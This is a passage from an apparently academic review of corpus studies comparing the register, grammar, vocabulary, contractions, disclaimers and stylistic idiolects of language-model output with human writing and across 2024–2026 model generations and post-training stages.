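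Shimazumi and Berber Sardinha tested a wider range of registers with 500 model texts from textbooks for learners of English, including essays, reports, reviews, letters and stories. Their first dimension contrasts personal features (contractions, emphatics, first- and second-person pronouns and adverbs of attitude) with impersonal ones (nominalizations, long words and prepositions). ChatGPT-3.5 scored close to the human writers in essays, reports and CVs, which call for impersonal prose. In registers where people wrote personally, its texts scored nearer to zero or on the impersonal side.

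One of its informal letters contains the sentence "According to the author, zoos are not black and white entities", which belongs in a summary or an essay. Adding contractions would not make it sound like a letter to a friend.

The prompts may be partly responsible. ChatGPT wrote a task description for each human text, then wrote a new text from that description. If the description covered the topic of a letter but not who was writing to whom, ChatGPT had little to adapt to when it wrote the new version.

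Berber Sardinha calls the underlying problem a "register deficit". He argues that models learn from huge collections of text that lack register labels and contain little spontaneous conversation. The shortage of conversation is a plausible reason for poor dialogue. The lack of labels is a weaker explanation, because surrounding text often reveals the register and base models continue many kinds of human writing well.

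His own 2024 study used Biber's dimensions to compare AI-generated and human texts in four registers: conversation, academic writing, news reports and student essays. The AI texts were more informational, less narrative and less persuasive than the human texts in all four. They were more abstract than the human texts in conversation but less abstract in academic writing, which is the pattern a slope below 1 would produce.

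A classifier correctly identified 79 percent of the AI texts and 69 percent of the human ones. Nieth and colleagues reported much higher figures, but they gave their classifier all 67 features and tested other models. Human and AI texts may overlap considerably on the broad dimensions of register and still differ in how often particular features occur.

Models can adapt well when the target is familiar. *AI or student writing?* (Goulart, Matte and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatGPT's essays, critiques and personal narratives with those of university students. According to Berber Sardinha's summary, the personal narratives were the most similar, because ChatGPT reproduced their informal tone better.

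Models can also adapt too much. Delfino and Berber Sardinha compared 2,000 song lyrics by people with 2,000 by ChatGPT-4, Gemini and two versions of Llama 2, in five musical genres. They ran the factor analysis on words instead of grammatical features. One dimension had words such as *warrior*, *voiceless* and *storyteller* at its positive pole. Gemini's rap averaged 85 on this dimension and ChatGPT's averaged 26, while human rap scored about 4.

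The researchers chose the words partly because they were unusually common in one model's version of one genre, which made a dimension of this kind more likely to appear. Even so, Gemini clearly wrote rap differently from its other lyrics. Its rap followed a stereotype of the genre more consistently than rappers' own lyrics do.

### The features that resist

Some features stayed too common or too rare in nearly every situation. All seven models that Nieth and colleagues tested used longer words than people in all five registers. They also used more present participial clauses, nominalizations and adjectives before nouns, except in the Qwen models' stories. They used the past tense less often than people did, except in stories by Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

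One story prompt is about how a Jeep ended up in the narrator's rooftop office again. The human-written story opens with leftover pizza in the fridge, and the passage the researchers reproduce contains no present participial clauses. Qwen, Llama and Gemma all use them. In the stories by Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, both narrators rub their temples within the first few lines.

Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Llama 3 Instruct both overuse participial clauses and nominalizations, and Dentella and colleagues found many nominalizations in ChatGPT-3.5's writing. The resistant features are thus largely the same across developers, so they are more like a dialect that tuned models share than an idiolect.

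Other deviations depend on the register. All seven models overused relative clauses such as *the way in which* in conversation, past participial clauses in stories, and split infinitives and phrases joined by *and* in academic writing. In the mostly written texts of Reinhart and colleagues, tuned models used these relative clauses only about half as often as people did. If the models in the two studies behave alike, this is another sign of a low slope, since they overuse the clauses in conversation, where people avoid them, and underuse them in writing.

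Nouns follow a similar pattern. The models used too many in conversation, stories and instructions, and too few in academic writing. This finding is less certain because Biber's list counts nominalizations separately from other nouns, so a model that writes *the utilization of* where a person writes *the use of* will appear to use fewer nouns.

A register classifier trained on all five datasets was right 88.1 percent of the time, less often than any of the five classifiers trained on a single dataset. Nieth and colleagues take this as a reason to study each register on its own. Accuracy would drop if different features identified model-written text in different registers. It could also drop if the features were the same throughout, because a rate of nominalizations that suggests a model wrote a conversation may be normal in a research paper.

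Individual models also have features that don't fit a shared dialect. Rudnicka and Juzek found that models answering the same prompts in 2026 used contractions at rates from about 1,200 to more than 30,000 per million words. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) shows that traces of a particular model carry over to other sources of prompts and to other languages. Across languages, the most robust evidence came from representations of a text's meaning. Part of what persists may therefore be the model's choice of subject matter, which a count of grammatical features can't capture.

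### No human baseline for a chat reply

All these tasks ask for a kind of text that people also write or speak, so the human rate h is available. A chat assistant's usual reply has no exact human counterpart, because few people immediately answer strangers' questions on any subject in several organized paragraphs.

The most similar large collections still differ in reply length and in the speakers' roles. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) compares real ChatGPT conversations with online chats between two people. ChatGPT's replies averaged 1,008 words and people's averaged 63. The people were equals exchanging views about things they had both read, while ChatGPT was serving a user. A difference in noun or pronoun use between these collections could come from the unequal roles as easily as from the model.

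Online support forums allow a closer comparison because a person and a model can answer the same post. *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries* (2025) compares replies by GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B with 138,758 human replies. The models' replies were longer and more analytical, with more articles and prepositions. They also matched the style of the user's post more closely than the human replies did, which is evidence of adaptation that studies of essays and news would miss. Some of this difference may come from length, because function-word rates are erratic in a two-line reply.

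People on these forums often reply from experience, so their situation still differs from a model's. *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (2026) compares human replies to family caregivers with AI replies prompted to sound like a peer's. The prompted replies may contain more personal narrative than ordinary AI support, but they contained less than the human replies and used words for anxiety about four times as often. A linguist would expect less narrative from a writer with no past to narrate, and a model could match the human rate only by inventing personal experiences.

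When a chatbot has a narrow job that people also do, human writing in that job can serve as a baseline. *Chatbots language design* (2021) studies chatbots that act as tourist assistants and tests how users respond when the register changes but the content stays similar. A general assistant has no single job of this kind. An analyst can still measure how its replies change between, say, a request for a recipe and a request for comfort, and check whether they change in the same direction as human writing. But without a human rate for each situation, the analyst cannot calculate how much of the expected change the assistant has made.

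## Models of 2024 and 2026 answering the same prompts

Researchers can compare assistants without a human baseline by giving old and new models the same prompts. Rudnicka and Juzek did this in August 2026 with twelve tuned models. They took the older models' texts from a collection another team made in 2024 and generated the newer models' texts themselves.

### Two cohorts and one repeated model

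The 2024 cohort consists of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B. The 2026 cohort consists of GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 3 14B and Mistral Nemo 12B. Each model wrote about 1,000 texts on each of four topics: climate change, global warming, maths anxiety and health misinformation.

All the texts on a topic answer the same prompt. *Cognitive networks identify AI biases on societal issues in Large Language Models* (De Duro, Franchino and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the same 2024 collection and gives the prompt's wording for three of the topics. The prompt asks what the model thinks, tells it to answer according to its "inner beliefs" and "not be afraid to say things as they are", and asks for the longest possible reply.

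De Duro and colleagues report using Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, although Rudnicka and Juzek list the model as Claude 3.5 Haiku. De Duro and colleagues also report running the two older OpenAI models at their default temperature with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." Rudnicka and Juzek ran all the newer models at a temperature of 0.5 with a different system prompt. For OpenAI's models, the temperature and system prompt therefore changed along with the version, which complicates the comparison.

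To check whether their own procedure affected the results, Rudnicka and Juzek also ran the old Mistral 7B again, twice.

### Counting words instead of grammatical features

Their main analysis is a principal component analysis of the 150 most frequent words in the texts on health misinformation. They divided each model's texts into samples of 10,000 words and gave every sample a score,

c = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₅₀z₁₅₀

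zⱼ is the standardized frequency of word j in the sample, and wⱼ is the word's weight. The weights maximize the variance of the scores across samples, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The method then finds a second component, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each word's standardized frequency has a variance of 1, so the total variance for the 150 words is 150. The first component accounts for 37.6 percent of this, as much as about 56 single words, and the second accounts for 11.6 percent.

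The weights look much smaller than Biber's loadings because they are on a different scale. With 150 words, the typical weight is only about 0.08 (1/√150). Multiplying a weight by the square root of the component's variance turns it into a correlation. *Evidence*, for example, has a weight of −0.12 on the second component, which becomes −0.12 × √17.4, or about −0.50, a substantial loading by Biber's standards.

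Biber's program counts grammatical features, so it distinguishes the *that* in *the flat that he let* from the one in *that is wrong*, while a word count treats them alike. A word count also includes subject words such as *vaccines*, so a component can mix the models' topics with their style.

Biber analyzed single texts, but a sample of 10,000 words contains about 33 of GPT-3.5's answers or 8 of GPT-5.4 Mini's. Combining answers averages out the differences between them and leaves mostly differences between models. Two words can therefore have large weights on the same component because the same models overuse both, even if the two words seldom occur in the same answer. The first component is also unrotated, so it reflects the largest overall difference, which may have several causes.

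### A divide between generations

The first component separates the two cohorts. All six 2024 models average between 5.28 and 10.79 on it, and five of the six models in the 2026 cohort average between −11.34 and −2.14. The exception is Mistral Nemo, at 4.59. It was released in mid-2024, so by date it belongs with the older models.

Zero on this scale is only the average of all the samples. Even Nemo scores below every model in the 2024 cohort, so ranking the twelve models by score separates the two cohorts completely. A random ranking would do this one time in 462.

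The reruns of Mistral 7B scored 8.05 and 7.93, close to the original's 8.27, so generating the texts two years later on another machine was not enough to move a model to the newer side. But this control doesn't cover the changed system prompt. The OpenAI models are the most extreme on both sides, with GPT-3.5 at 10.79 and GPT-5.4 Mini at −11.34. In the Prague experiment, a different system prompt was enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo write like its successors.

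The words typical of the newer models include *because*, *but*, *not*, *than*, *is*, *are*, *do*, *truth* and *real*. Those typical of the older ones include *information*, *theories*, *individuals*, *sources*, *professionals*, *promoting* and *and*. Rudnicka and Juzek describe a change from formal, hedged prose built on abstract nouns to direct argument with finite verbs. About a third of the 150 words barely distinguish the cohorts.

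The second component doesn't order the models by generation. Gemini 3 Flash is at one end, along with the words *must*, *science* and *society*, and Mistral 7B is at the other, along with *I*, *believe*, *harm* and *false*. Since several articles and prepositions also have large weights on this component, Rudnicka and Juzek interpret it cautiously, as a possible difference in how the models frame the topic.

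### Contractions

One of the words associated with the newer models was a stray *t*, left over when the software split words like *don't*. Rudnicka and Juzek therefore counted contractions in the same texts. They searched for eight apostrophe characters because the models don't all use the same one. The table gives rates per million words.

| Model | Cohort | All contractions | Negatives (*don't*) | *'s* (*it's*) |
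|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2024 | 120 | 13 | 104 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 1,085 | 242 | 784 |
| Claude Haiku | 2024 | 2,550 | 29 | 2,041 |
| Mistral 7B | 2024 | 2,956 | 58 | 2,839 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 4,536 | 159 | 3,877 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | 5,502 | 80 | 4,876 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2026 | 1,236 | 723 | 351 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2026 | 1,564 | 1,358 | 153 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 2026 | 2,260 | 226 | 1,961 |
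| OLMo 3 7B | 2026 | 4,908 | 1,048 | 3,409 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 2026 | 7,505 | 932 | 5,251 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2026 | 30,612 | 14,549 | 9,225 |

Claude Haiku's contraction rate rose twelvefold. The other five newer models average 3,494, only 25 percent more than the 2024 cohort's 2,792. A difference of this size can arise without any change of model, since the two reruns of Mistral 7B produced 23 and 25 percent more contractions than the original run. The reruns nearly agree, which suggests that the software or its settings, rather than chance, caused the increase.

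Even without Claude Haiku 4.5, the five remaining newer models average 857 negative contractions per million, nearly nine times the older models' 97. But those five use *'s* forms slightly less often than the 2024 models do.

Yaeger-Dror, who studied negatives in American speech and writing, argues that linguists should treat negative contractions separately from contractions of auxiliary verbs. A speaker who disagrees may contract *not* to make the disagreement less prominent, or use the full form because the negative carries the main information. Both considerations apply to an essay that has to contradict false health claims. The newer models also use the full word *not* more often, so part of the increase in negative contractions is probably because they deny more things, not because they deny them more casually.

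*Conversation and speech in American English*, a case study for students that applies Biber's method to 125 texts, gives human rates for comparison. The mean is 11.04 contractions per 1,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 15.72. Conversation has about 35 per 1,000, which is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and public speech has about 22. Claude Haiku 4.5's essays have 30.6, almost as many as conversation and 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. The older Claude Haiku is 0.5 standard deviations below the mean, and GPT-5.4 Mini is 0.6 below. The models' positions are approximate and slightly too low, because Rudnicka and Juzek searched for 35 forms and left out some common ones, such as *you'll* and *he's*.

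### One shift of register or several

Most of the changes on the first component resemble a move along Biber's Dimension 1. *Because*, *not*, present-tense verbs and *be* as a main verb all count towards its involved pole. All four, along with contractions, are well above average in the case study's American conversations.

GPT-5.4 Mini doesn't fit that pattern. It's the most extreme of the newer models on the first component, but it uses contractions at less than a twentieth of the rate in conversation. On Dimension 1, the change in contractions from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4 Mini accounts for 0.07 points, compared with 1.8 points for the two Claude models. If GPT-5.4 Mini has moved to another register, the formal opinion piece is a better candidate than conversation, since its writers may use *because*, *but* and *not* to argue while still avoiding contractions.

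Claude Haiku 4.5 looks more conversational. Leaving aside negative contractions and *'s* forms, it uses *we're*, *you're* and *they're* 4,493 times per million words, nearly eight times as often as any other model. The newer models may therefore have changed in at least two ways, with all of them becoming more argumentative and largely Claude alone becoming less formal.

Neither is certain to be a change of register. Contractions could be a habit that Claude Haiku 4.5 has in any kind of text. To find out, researchers would need to count these features in each answer, to see whether contractions rise and fall with pronouns and nouns. They would also need to prompt the model for other kinds of text, such as a business memo.

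The prompt may also explain the difference. It asks for frank opinions, and *truth* and *real* are words one might expect in a frank reply. The newer models may have done what the prompt asked, while the older ones wrote their usual cautious exposition. In that case the generations differ in how well they adapt to a situation, and the newer models might be as formal as the older ones when asked for an encyclopedia entry. A comparison based on one kind of task can't distinguish this from a change in the models' default register.

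### Opposite trends in disclaimers

Rudnicka and Juzek also recorded how many texts open with a safety disclaimer. The share rose from older to newer Claude models, reaching 46 percent in Claude Haiku 4.5, but fell sharply in the GPT line, to 0.2 percent in GPT-5.4 Mini. Hardly any model refused to answer.

Claude Haiku 4.5 combines the most casual wording with the most disclaimers, while GPT-5.4 Mini is formal and almost never opens with a disclaimer. In these two models, contractions are not a sign of less caution. Similarly, two generations of agents may act differently even if their prose is the same.

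As opening formulas, the disclaimers are a feature of genre in Biber and Conrad's sense, but they may also reflect a disposition. A prompt about "inner beliefs" can lead a model to explain that it is an AI or to avoid taking sides. Rudnicka and Juzek's program searches for typical phrases, so it can't show whether the model went on to give an opinion. That would require scoring opinions separately. The drop in disclaimers across the GPT models may also be partly due to the system prompt, because "You are a helpful assistant" states the model's role and the later prompt doesn't.

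Disclaimers and references to being an AI were most frequent in the texts on climate change and global warming. Because their frequency depends so much on the topic, they are not a clear case of idiolect.

### The case for model idiolects

Rudnicka and Juzek conclude that each model has an idiolect, although none was told to write distinctively. Models differ in the length of their answers and sentences, in their common words and in their contractions, while texts from the same model are much alike. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, contracts mostly negatives, whereas *'s* forms are the most common type in nearly every other model. The reruns of Mistral 7B show that a model's profile on the common words can be reproduced.

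Rudnicka had proposed the idea for ChatGPT and Gemini in Scientific American in July 2025. In an earlier analysis of the two models' texts on diabetes, she used Burrows's Delta, which measures the distance between texts by averaging the differences in their standardized word frequencies. A random tenth of ChatGPT's texts had a distance of 0.92 from all of ChatGPT's texts and 1.49 from Gemini's. A random tenth of Gemini's texts had a distance of 0.84 from all of Gemini's texts and 1.45 from ChatGPT's. ChatGPT preferred *glucose* where Gemini preferred *sugar*. The distances within each model are shorter partly because each sample was included in the set it was compared with.

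*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* provides independent evidence that models are recognizable. Its classifier identified which of five models (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek) had written a text with 97.1 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 20 percent. The differences are hard for people to notice. The researchers themselves were right only 60 to 70 percent of the time when choosing between two models, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*. The patterns persisted after another model had rewritten, summarized or translated the texts, so some of them must lie in the content rather than the wording, as in the study by Modarres and colleagues.

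An idiolect must be recognizable and persist across situations. The component analysis and the contraction counts cover only health misinformation, and every text in them answers the same prompt. A columnist who answered one question a thousand times would also produce very uniform texts, but they wouldn't show how she writes letters. The analysis therefore shows that each model has a stable way of answering this prompt, but not that the style persists elsewhere.

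De Duro and colleagues provide some evidence across topics by listing the words four older models used most often when prompted about climate change, global warming and health misinformation. For all three topics, Claude 3 Haiku's lists include *I* but not *we*, while those of GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B include *we*. Claude also used *scientific* unusually often for each topic. The evidence is limited because the prompts differ only in the topic they name, and climate change and global warming are almost the same topic.

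Differences in answer length also complicate the comparison. GPT-3.5's answers on health misinformation average about 300 words and GPT-5.4 Mini's about 1,260. Using equal samples of 10,000 words doesn't solve this, because GPT-3.5's samples contain four times as many openings and conclusions, along with any stock phrases that go with them. GPT-3.5 also has 30 samples and GPT-5.4 Mini has 125, so wordier models have more influence on the components. Rudnicka and Juzek warn that length affects their measures of vocabulary.

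The cohorts also include different kinds of model. GPT-4o was a flagship model when it came out, but GPT-5.4 Mini is a small model for its generation. The 2024 cohort has a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, while the largest open model in the 2026 cohort has 14 billion. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral have models in both. De Duro and colleagues caution that the differences they found between models may come from size, and differences between the cohorts may too. Yearly releases of one open model family, in matching sizes, allow a cleaner comparison.

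Rudnicka and Juzek found that a model's generation predicts its style better than its family does. If models have idiolects, these therefore belong to single versions, since an idiolect shared across the Claude or GPT line would have made family the better predictor. They suggest that several developers may have bought training data from the same providers, whose material changed between 2024 and 2026. A change shared by competing companies is more like a change in a community's language than in one speaker's habits. They also found that human texts from Reddit and the news agency Reuters varied more than the models' texts, both between writers and within each writer's work. The models are more consistent than people and more like each other, although the human texts were not answers to the same prompts.

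### Grammar and vocabulary in two generations

In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) compared the grammatical variety of an earlier pair of model generations. They gave each model *New York Times* headlines and the first three words of each article, and asked it to write the opening paragraph. The older models were base models from 2023, namely Falcon 7B, Mistral 7B and four sizes of LLaMA. The newer ones were tuned models, namely GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, a later Mistral 7B and three sizes of Qwen 2.5. The researchers compared the results with the newspaper's own opening paragraphs from 2023–24 and 2025.

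They analysed every sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a set of explicit rules that linguists have written for English. It identifies the constructions in a sentence and assigns each word a detailed type, such as a verb that takes a noun phrase as its object. Gude and colleagues then measured the variety of these constructions and types with two indices from ecology,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ and D = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

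where pᵢ is the share of construction or type i. If a text uses four constructions equally often, H is 1.39 and D is 0.75. If one of the four makes up 70 percent and the others 10 percent each, H falls to 0.94 and D to 0.48. Rare constructions affect H more than D.

The newspaper's variety hardly changed between the two periods. Its journalists used more varied constructions than any model, and the base models used more varied constructions than the tuned models. The base models also used a wider variety of word types than either the journalists or the tuned models.

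The tuned models used more nouns with modifiers and more participial clauses (*killing all on board*), much as Reinhart and colleagues found. The base models used more personal pronouns. Sentence length changed even more than these features did.

| Source | Tokens per sentence | Sentences of up to 15 tokens | Sentences the grammar could parse |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 2023–24 | 22.3 | 33% | 93.4% |
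| Base models of 2023 | 18.2–19.4 | 35–39% | 96.4–97.7% |
| *New York Times*, 2025 | 22.2 | 32% | 94.8% |
| Tuned models | 25.6–29.9 | 1–4% | 97.9–98.5% |

The tuned models' longer sentences are also more regular than the journalists'. For sentences of 31 to 35 tokens, the program took an average of 13 seconds per sentence on the journalists' texts and 8 to 10 on the tuned models'. The percentages in the last column are less comparable, because the researchers gave the program 31 gigabytes of memory for the later texts and 21 for the earlier ones.

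Gude and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning narrowed the models' range, but their design can't separate the effect of tuning from that of model age, since all the older models were base models and all the newer ones were tuned. The prompts also differed: the base models continued the text, while the tuned models were told to act as a professional journalist and write one paragraph of, for example, two or three sentences. Such a limit may lead a model to put more into each sentence. Mistral 7B comes closest to a matched pair because both versions have the same number of parameters. Its average sentence grew from 18.4 to 25.9 tokens and its share of short sentences fell from 38 to 4 percent, but its prompt and version number changed along with its training.

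The tuned models also used fewer names, dates and measurements, and GPT-4o wrote very few quotations. Gude and colleagues suspect that developers had trained the models to avoid false statements. A model given only a headline has no record of what witnesses said, so it can avoid inventing quotations by leaving them out. If they are right, a change in disposition altered the grammar and made the texts less like news, which relies on names and quotations. They didn't test this explanation, which would require giving the models the facts and checking whether the names and quotations returned.

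GPT-4o is one of the newer models in this study and one of the older ones in Rudnicka and Juzek's. Tuned models wrote more noun-heavy prose than base models in this study, but in Rudnicka and Juzek's the 2026 models moved away from that style. The 2026 models also wrote shorter sentences on the whole, whereas tuned models had written longer ones than base models. News paragraphs and opinion essays are different tasks, so the two studies don't form a single series, but they don't support the idea that each new generation goes further in the same direction.

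## Five open model families and two post-training pipelines

Only three developers had models in both of Rudnicka and Juzek's cohorts, so part of the change they found could come from the mix of models. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared releases from 2024, 2025 and 2026, one per year from each of the same five open families: Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite. It also compared two models at each stage of post-training.

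### Twenty-five measures of similarity

The researchers selected 300 open-ended requests from a collection of real conversations with chatbots, including requests for jokes, emails, explanations and opinions. They deleted any instructions about style or format, such as a demand for bullet points, so that the requests wouldn't determine either one. After discarding faulty answers, they had at least 30 answers from every model to each of 279 requests. To compare across models, they added DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Nano, for a total of 18 models.

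They compared meaning mainly by the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that texts on related subjects get similar numbers. A finer measure matches each sentence in one answer with the most similar sentence in the other, and two other measures track shared wording. They also measured how varied and how common the vocabulary is. Their grammar comparison covers the shares of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, the relations between words in a sentence, and the use of function words.

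The remaining measures concern structure (length, paragraphs, headers and lists) and presentation, which includes punctuation, emotion, bold type, and opening and closing formulas. Opening formulas include *Sure!* and *That's a great question*, and closing formulas include *I hope this helps*. The grammatical measures are much coarser than Biber's 67 features. Contractions and nominalizations, for example, have no category of their own.

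### Distance within a model and between models

For each measure, Qiu and colleagues computed three average distances. The distance within a model, W, compares two answers by one model to the same request. The distance between models, B, compares answers by two different models to the same request. For the third, R, they drew random pairs from all requests and models, so the two answers nearly always differ in both. They combine the three in a score,

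N = (R − B) / (R − W)

N is 1 if answers by different models are as similar as answers by the same model. It is 0 if two models' answers to the same request are no more similar than a random pair.

The denominator is the sum of R − B, which is how much closer two answers are when they share a request, and B − W, which is how much closer they get when they also share a model. N is therefore the share of the total that comes from the request. A feature of register should have a high N because it depends on what the user asked for, while one model's habit should have a low N.

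| Measure | Within a model (W) | Between models (B) | Random pairs (R) | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | .101 | .176 | .895 | .905 |
| Parts of speech | .016 | .034 | .077 | .715 |
| Types of function word | .018 | .036 | .079 | .704 |
| Any list | .072 | .161 | .368 | .700 |
| Bold or italic type | .073 | .235 | .327 | .364 |
| Variety of vocabulary | 21.57 | 38.18 | 46.46 | .332 |
| Any header | .080 | .404 | .507 | .242 |
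| Opening formula | .068 | .324 | .357 | .115 |
| Closing formula | .100 | .304 | .327 | .101 |

Two answers to the same request are .043 closer in their use of parts of speech than answers to different requests, and another .018 closer if the same model wrote both. For opening formulas, the figures are .033 and .256. Grammar depends mostly on the request, while openings, closings and headers depend mostly on the model. These last three conventions persist across situations as an idiolect does, although each is a genre feature in Biber and Conrad's terms.

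For yes-or-no features, the distances have a simple meaning. Suppose one model uses a header in a share p of its answers and another in a share q. Two of their answers disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), while two answers by a single model with rate p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Subtracting the average distance within the two models from the distance between them leaves

(p − q)²

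For openings, this difference averages .324 − .068 = .256, and its square root is about .51. The two models in a typical pair therefore differ by about 50 percentage points in how often they open an answer to the same request with a formula. By the same calculation, the gap is 57 points for headers, 45 for closings and 30 for lists. With differences this large, some models use a formula nearly always and others hardly ever.

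The shared grammar should be interpreted more cautiously. A request determines the topic as well as the situation, and a list of puppy names will contain many nouns no matter who writes it. Even on parts of speech, answers by two different models are about twice as far apart as two answers by the same model. The comparison also includes no human texts, so these distances would not reveal a habit shared by all 18 models, such as overusing participial clauses. The models' grammar could be similar because they all adapt well to the request or because they all use the same dialect.

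Readers may hardly notice the conventions that best separate models. In the same study, eight people rated how similar 90 pairs of answers were in form. Their ratings correlated at .59 with whether the two answers matched in their use of lists, but at only −.01 with whether their openings matched and .03 with whether their closings did. Someone who sees the same opening every day may give it more weight than a rater who sees it once. Embeddings had no significant correlation with the ratings of form (.14), so they are a poor tool for studying an assistant's style.

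### More consistent, but further apart

Between 2024 and 2026, the distance within models changed significantly on 22 of the 25 measures and fell on 17 of those 22. The distance between models changed significantly on 21 measures and rose on 14 of those 21. On most measures, newer models repeat themselves more and resemble each other less. For word frequency, meaning how common a model's words are in English generally, the distance within models fell from .097 to .080, while the distance between models rose from .138 to .183.

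| Measure | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Closing formula | +169.0% |
| Opening formula | +85.1% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Word frequency | +32.5% |
| Response length | +31.5% |
| Matching sentences | +9.6% |
| Any header | +8.0% (not significant) |
| Embeddings | −10.0% |
| List items per 100 words | −21.1% |
| Paragraphs per 100 words | −22.3% |
| Any list | −39.8% |

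Earlier studies based on embeddings had concluded that language models were becoming more alike. Qiu and colleagues found the same with embeddings, but got different results with finer measures. Answers by different models now resemble each other more in general content, but they have fewer closely matching sentences and less wording in common. Models have also become more alike in when they use lists, but less alike in whether they open by welcoming the user's question or end with an offer of help.

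Grammar also changed somewhat. The average difference between two models in function words per 100 words rose from 4.0 among the older models to 5.2 among the newer ones. Prose packed with nouns and adjectives usually has fewer function words, so the newer models may differ more in density than the older ones did. This is compatible with Rudnicka and Juzek's finding that the newer models share a shift in their common words, since models can change in the same direction by different amounts.

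The largest percentages are less dramatic than they look, because five families make only ten pairs and each family is in four of them. Suppose all five models closed 10 percent of their answers with a formula in 2024. Two answers by different models would then differ in whether they had a formulaic closing 18 percent of the time. If one model raised its rate to 90 percent, the figure for its four pairs would rise to 82 percent, and the average over all ten pairs would rise to 43.6 percent, an increase of 142 percent. A change in one family could therefore account for most of the change in closings.

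The significance tests can't rule this out. Qiu and colleagues obtained their confidence intervals by resampling the requests, so the intervals show whether a result would hold for other requests to these same models, but not whether it would hold for other families. Model size also varied. Granite stayed at 8 billion parameters, but Gemma grew from 9 to 12 billion and Qwen shrank from 14 to 9 billion. The 2026 OLMo model is a DPO checkpoint (a copy saved during training), because its developers released nothing later, while the 2025 one had been through RLVR. The researchers therefore call the trends descriptive and don't attribute them to any single cause.

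### From SFT to RLVR in two pipelines

To see where the conventions come from, Qiu and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Instruct with Tülu 3, an assistant built on Llama 3.1 8B. The Allen Institute for AI developed both post-training pipelines and released checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR. Qiu and colleagues used 263 of the requests to measure the distance between the two models at each stage.

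The two models' outputs became more similar in meaning. Their embedding distance was 0.252 after SFT, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR, so nearly all of the convergence after SFT happened at DPO. For comparison, the average distance between two of the 18 finished models was 0.176. The outputs also had more matching sentences and shared wording, and their grammatical profiles moved closer together.

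The two models' distinctive habits of opening, closing and formatting were pronounced by the end of SFT. By the end of RLVR, the models differed even more often in their headers, openings and closings. The difference in list density shrank, while the difference in variety of vocabulary grew at DPO and then declined at RLVR.

A model can pick up incidental habits from its data at either stage, so different example answers could have given the two models different openings at SFT, and DPO could then have strengthened those openings. Shared content may have risen at DPO simply because one institute used similar preference data for both models. A third pipeline from another developer would help to settle this.

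### Base models as a reference point

The claim that conventions appear at SFT depends on a comparison with the base models, which Qiu and colleagues treat only as a reference. A base model tends to be unstable when asked a question directly, so they showed it three example requests with answers before each new request. The post-trained models received no examples.

A base model picks up the format of its examples as well as the task. In one example, the request is for a movie title and its literal opposite, and the answer puts the labels *Movie Title* and *Literal Opposite* in bold. The researchers therefore ran each base model twice, once with such formatting in the examples and once without. Removing the formatting also raised the share of answers that their filter discarded, from 9 to 24 percent for OLMo's base model and from 9 to 18 percent for Llama's.

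Both base models were also given the same examples, which could make their answers look alike regardless of their training. An increase in distance from base to SFT may therefore partly reflect the removal of those examples. Comparisons among the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints are more reliable because all of them received identical prompts.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that SFT for OLMo 3 Instruct starts from the SFT checkpoint of OLMo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before answering, rather than from the base model. OLMo 3 Instruct has therefore had two rounds of SFT on different data, though they look like one stage in the comparison with Tülu 3.

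### Where OLMo 3 loses variety

Karouzos and colleagues studied 13 checkpoints of OLMo 3 at 7 billion parameters. One is the base model. Six come from the Think and Instruct lines, with one checkpoint per line after each of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The other six are "RL-Zero" models, trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. Each checkpoint answered every prompt 16 times, on 15 tasks ranging from news summaries to stories.

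The main measure is the average embedding distance between the 16 answers, the same idea as Qiu and colleagues' within-model distance. The table shows, in percentage points, how much of the base model's diversity each stage removed or restored.

| Models and task | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, all 15 tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
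| Instruct, conversations about values | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22% |
| Instruct, difficult user requests | −61 | −2 | −1 | 35% |
| Instruct, simple instructions | −47 | −15 | −2 | 35% |
| Instruct, stories | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37% |
| Instruct, CNN and Daily Mail summaries | −20 | −53 | −1 | 26% |
| RL-Zero, all 15 tasks | – | – | – | 93% |

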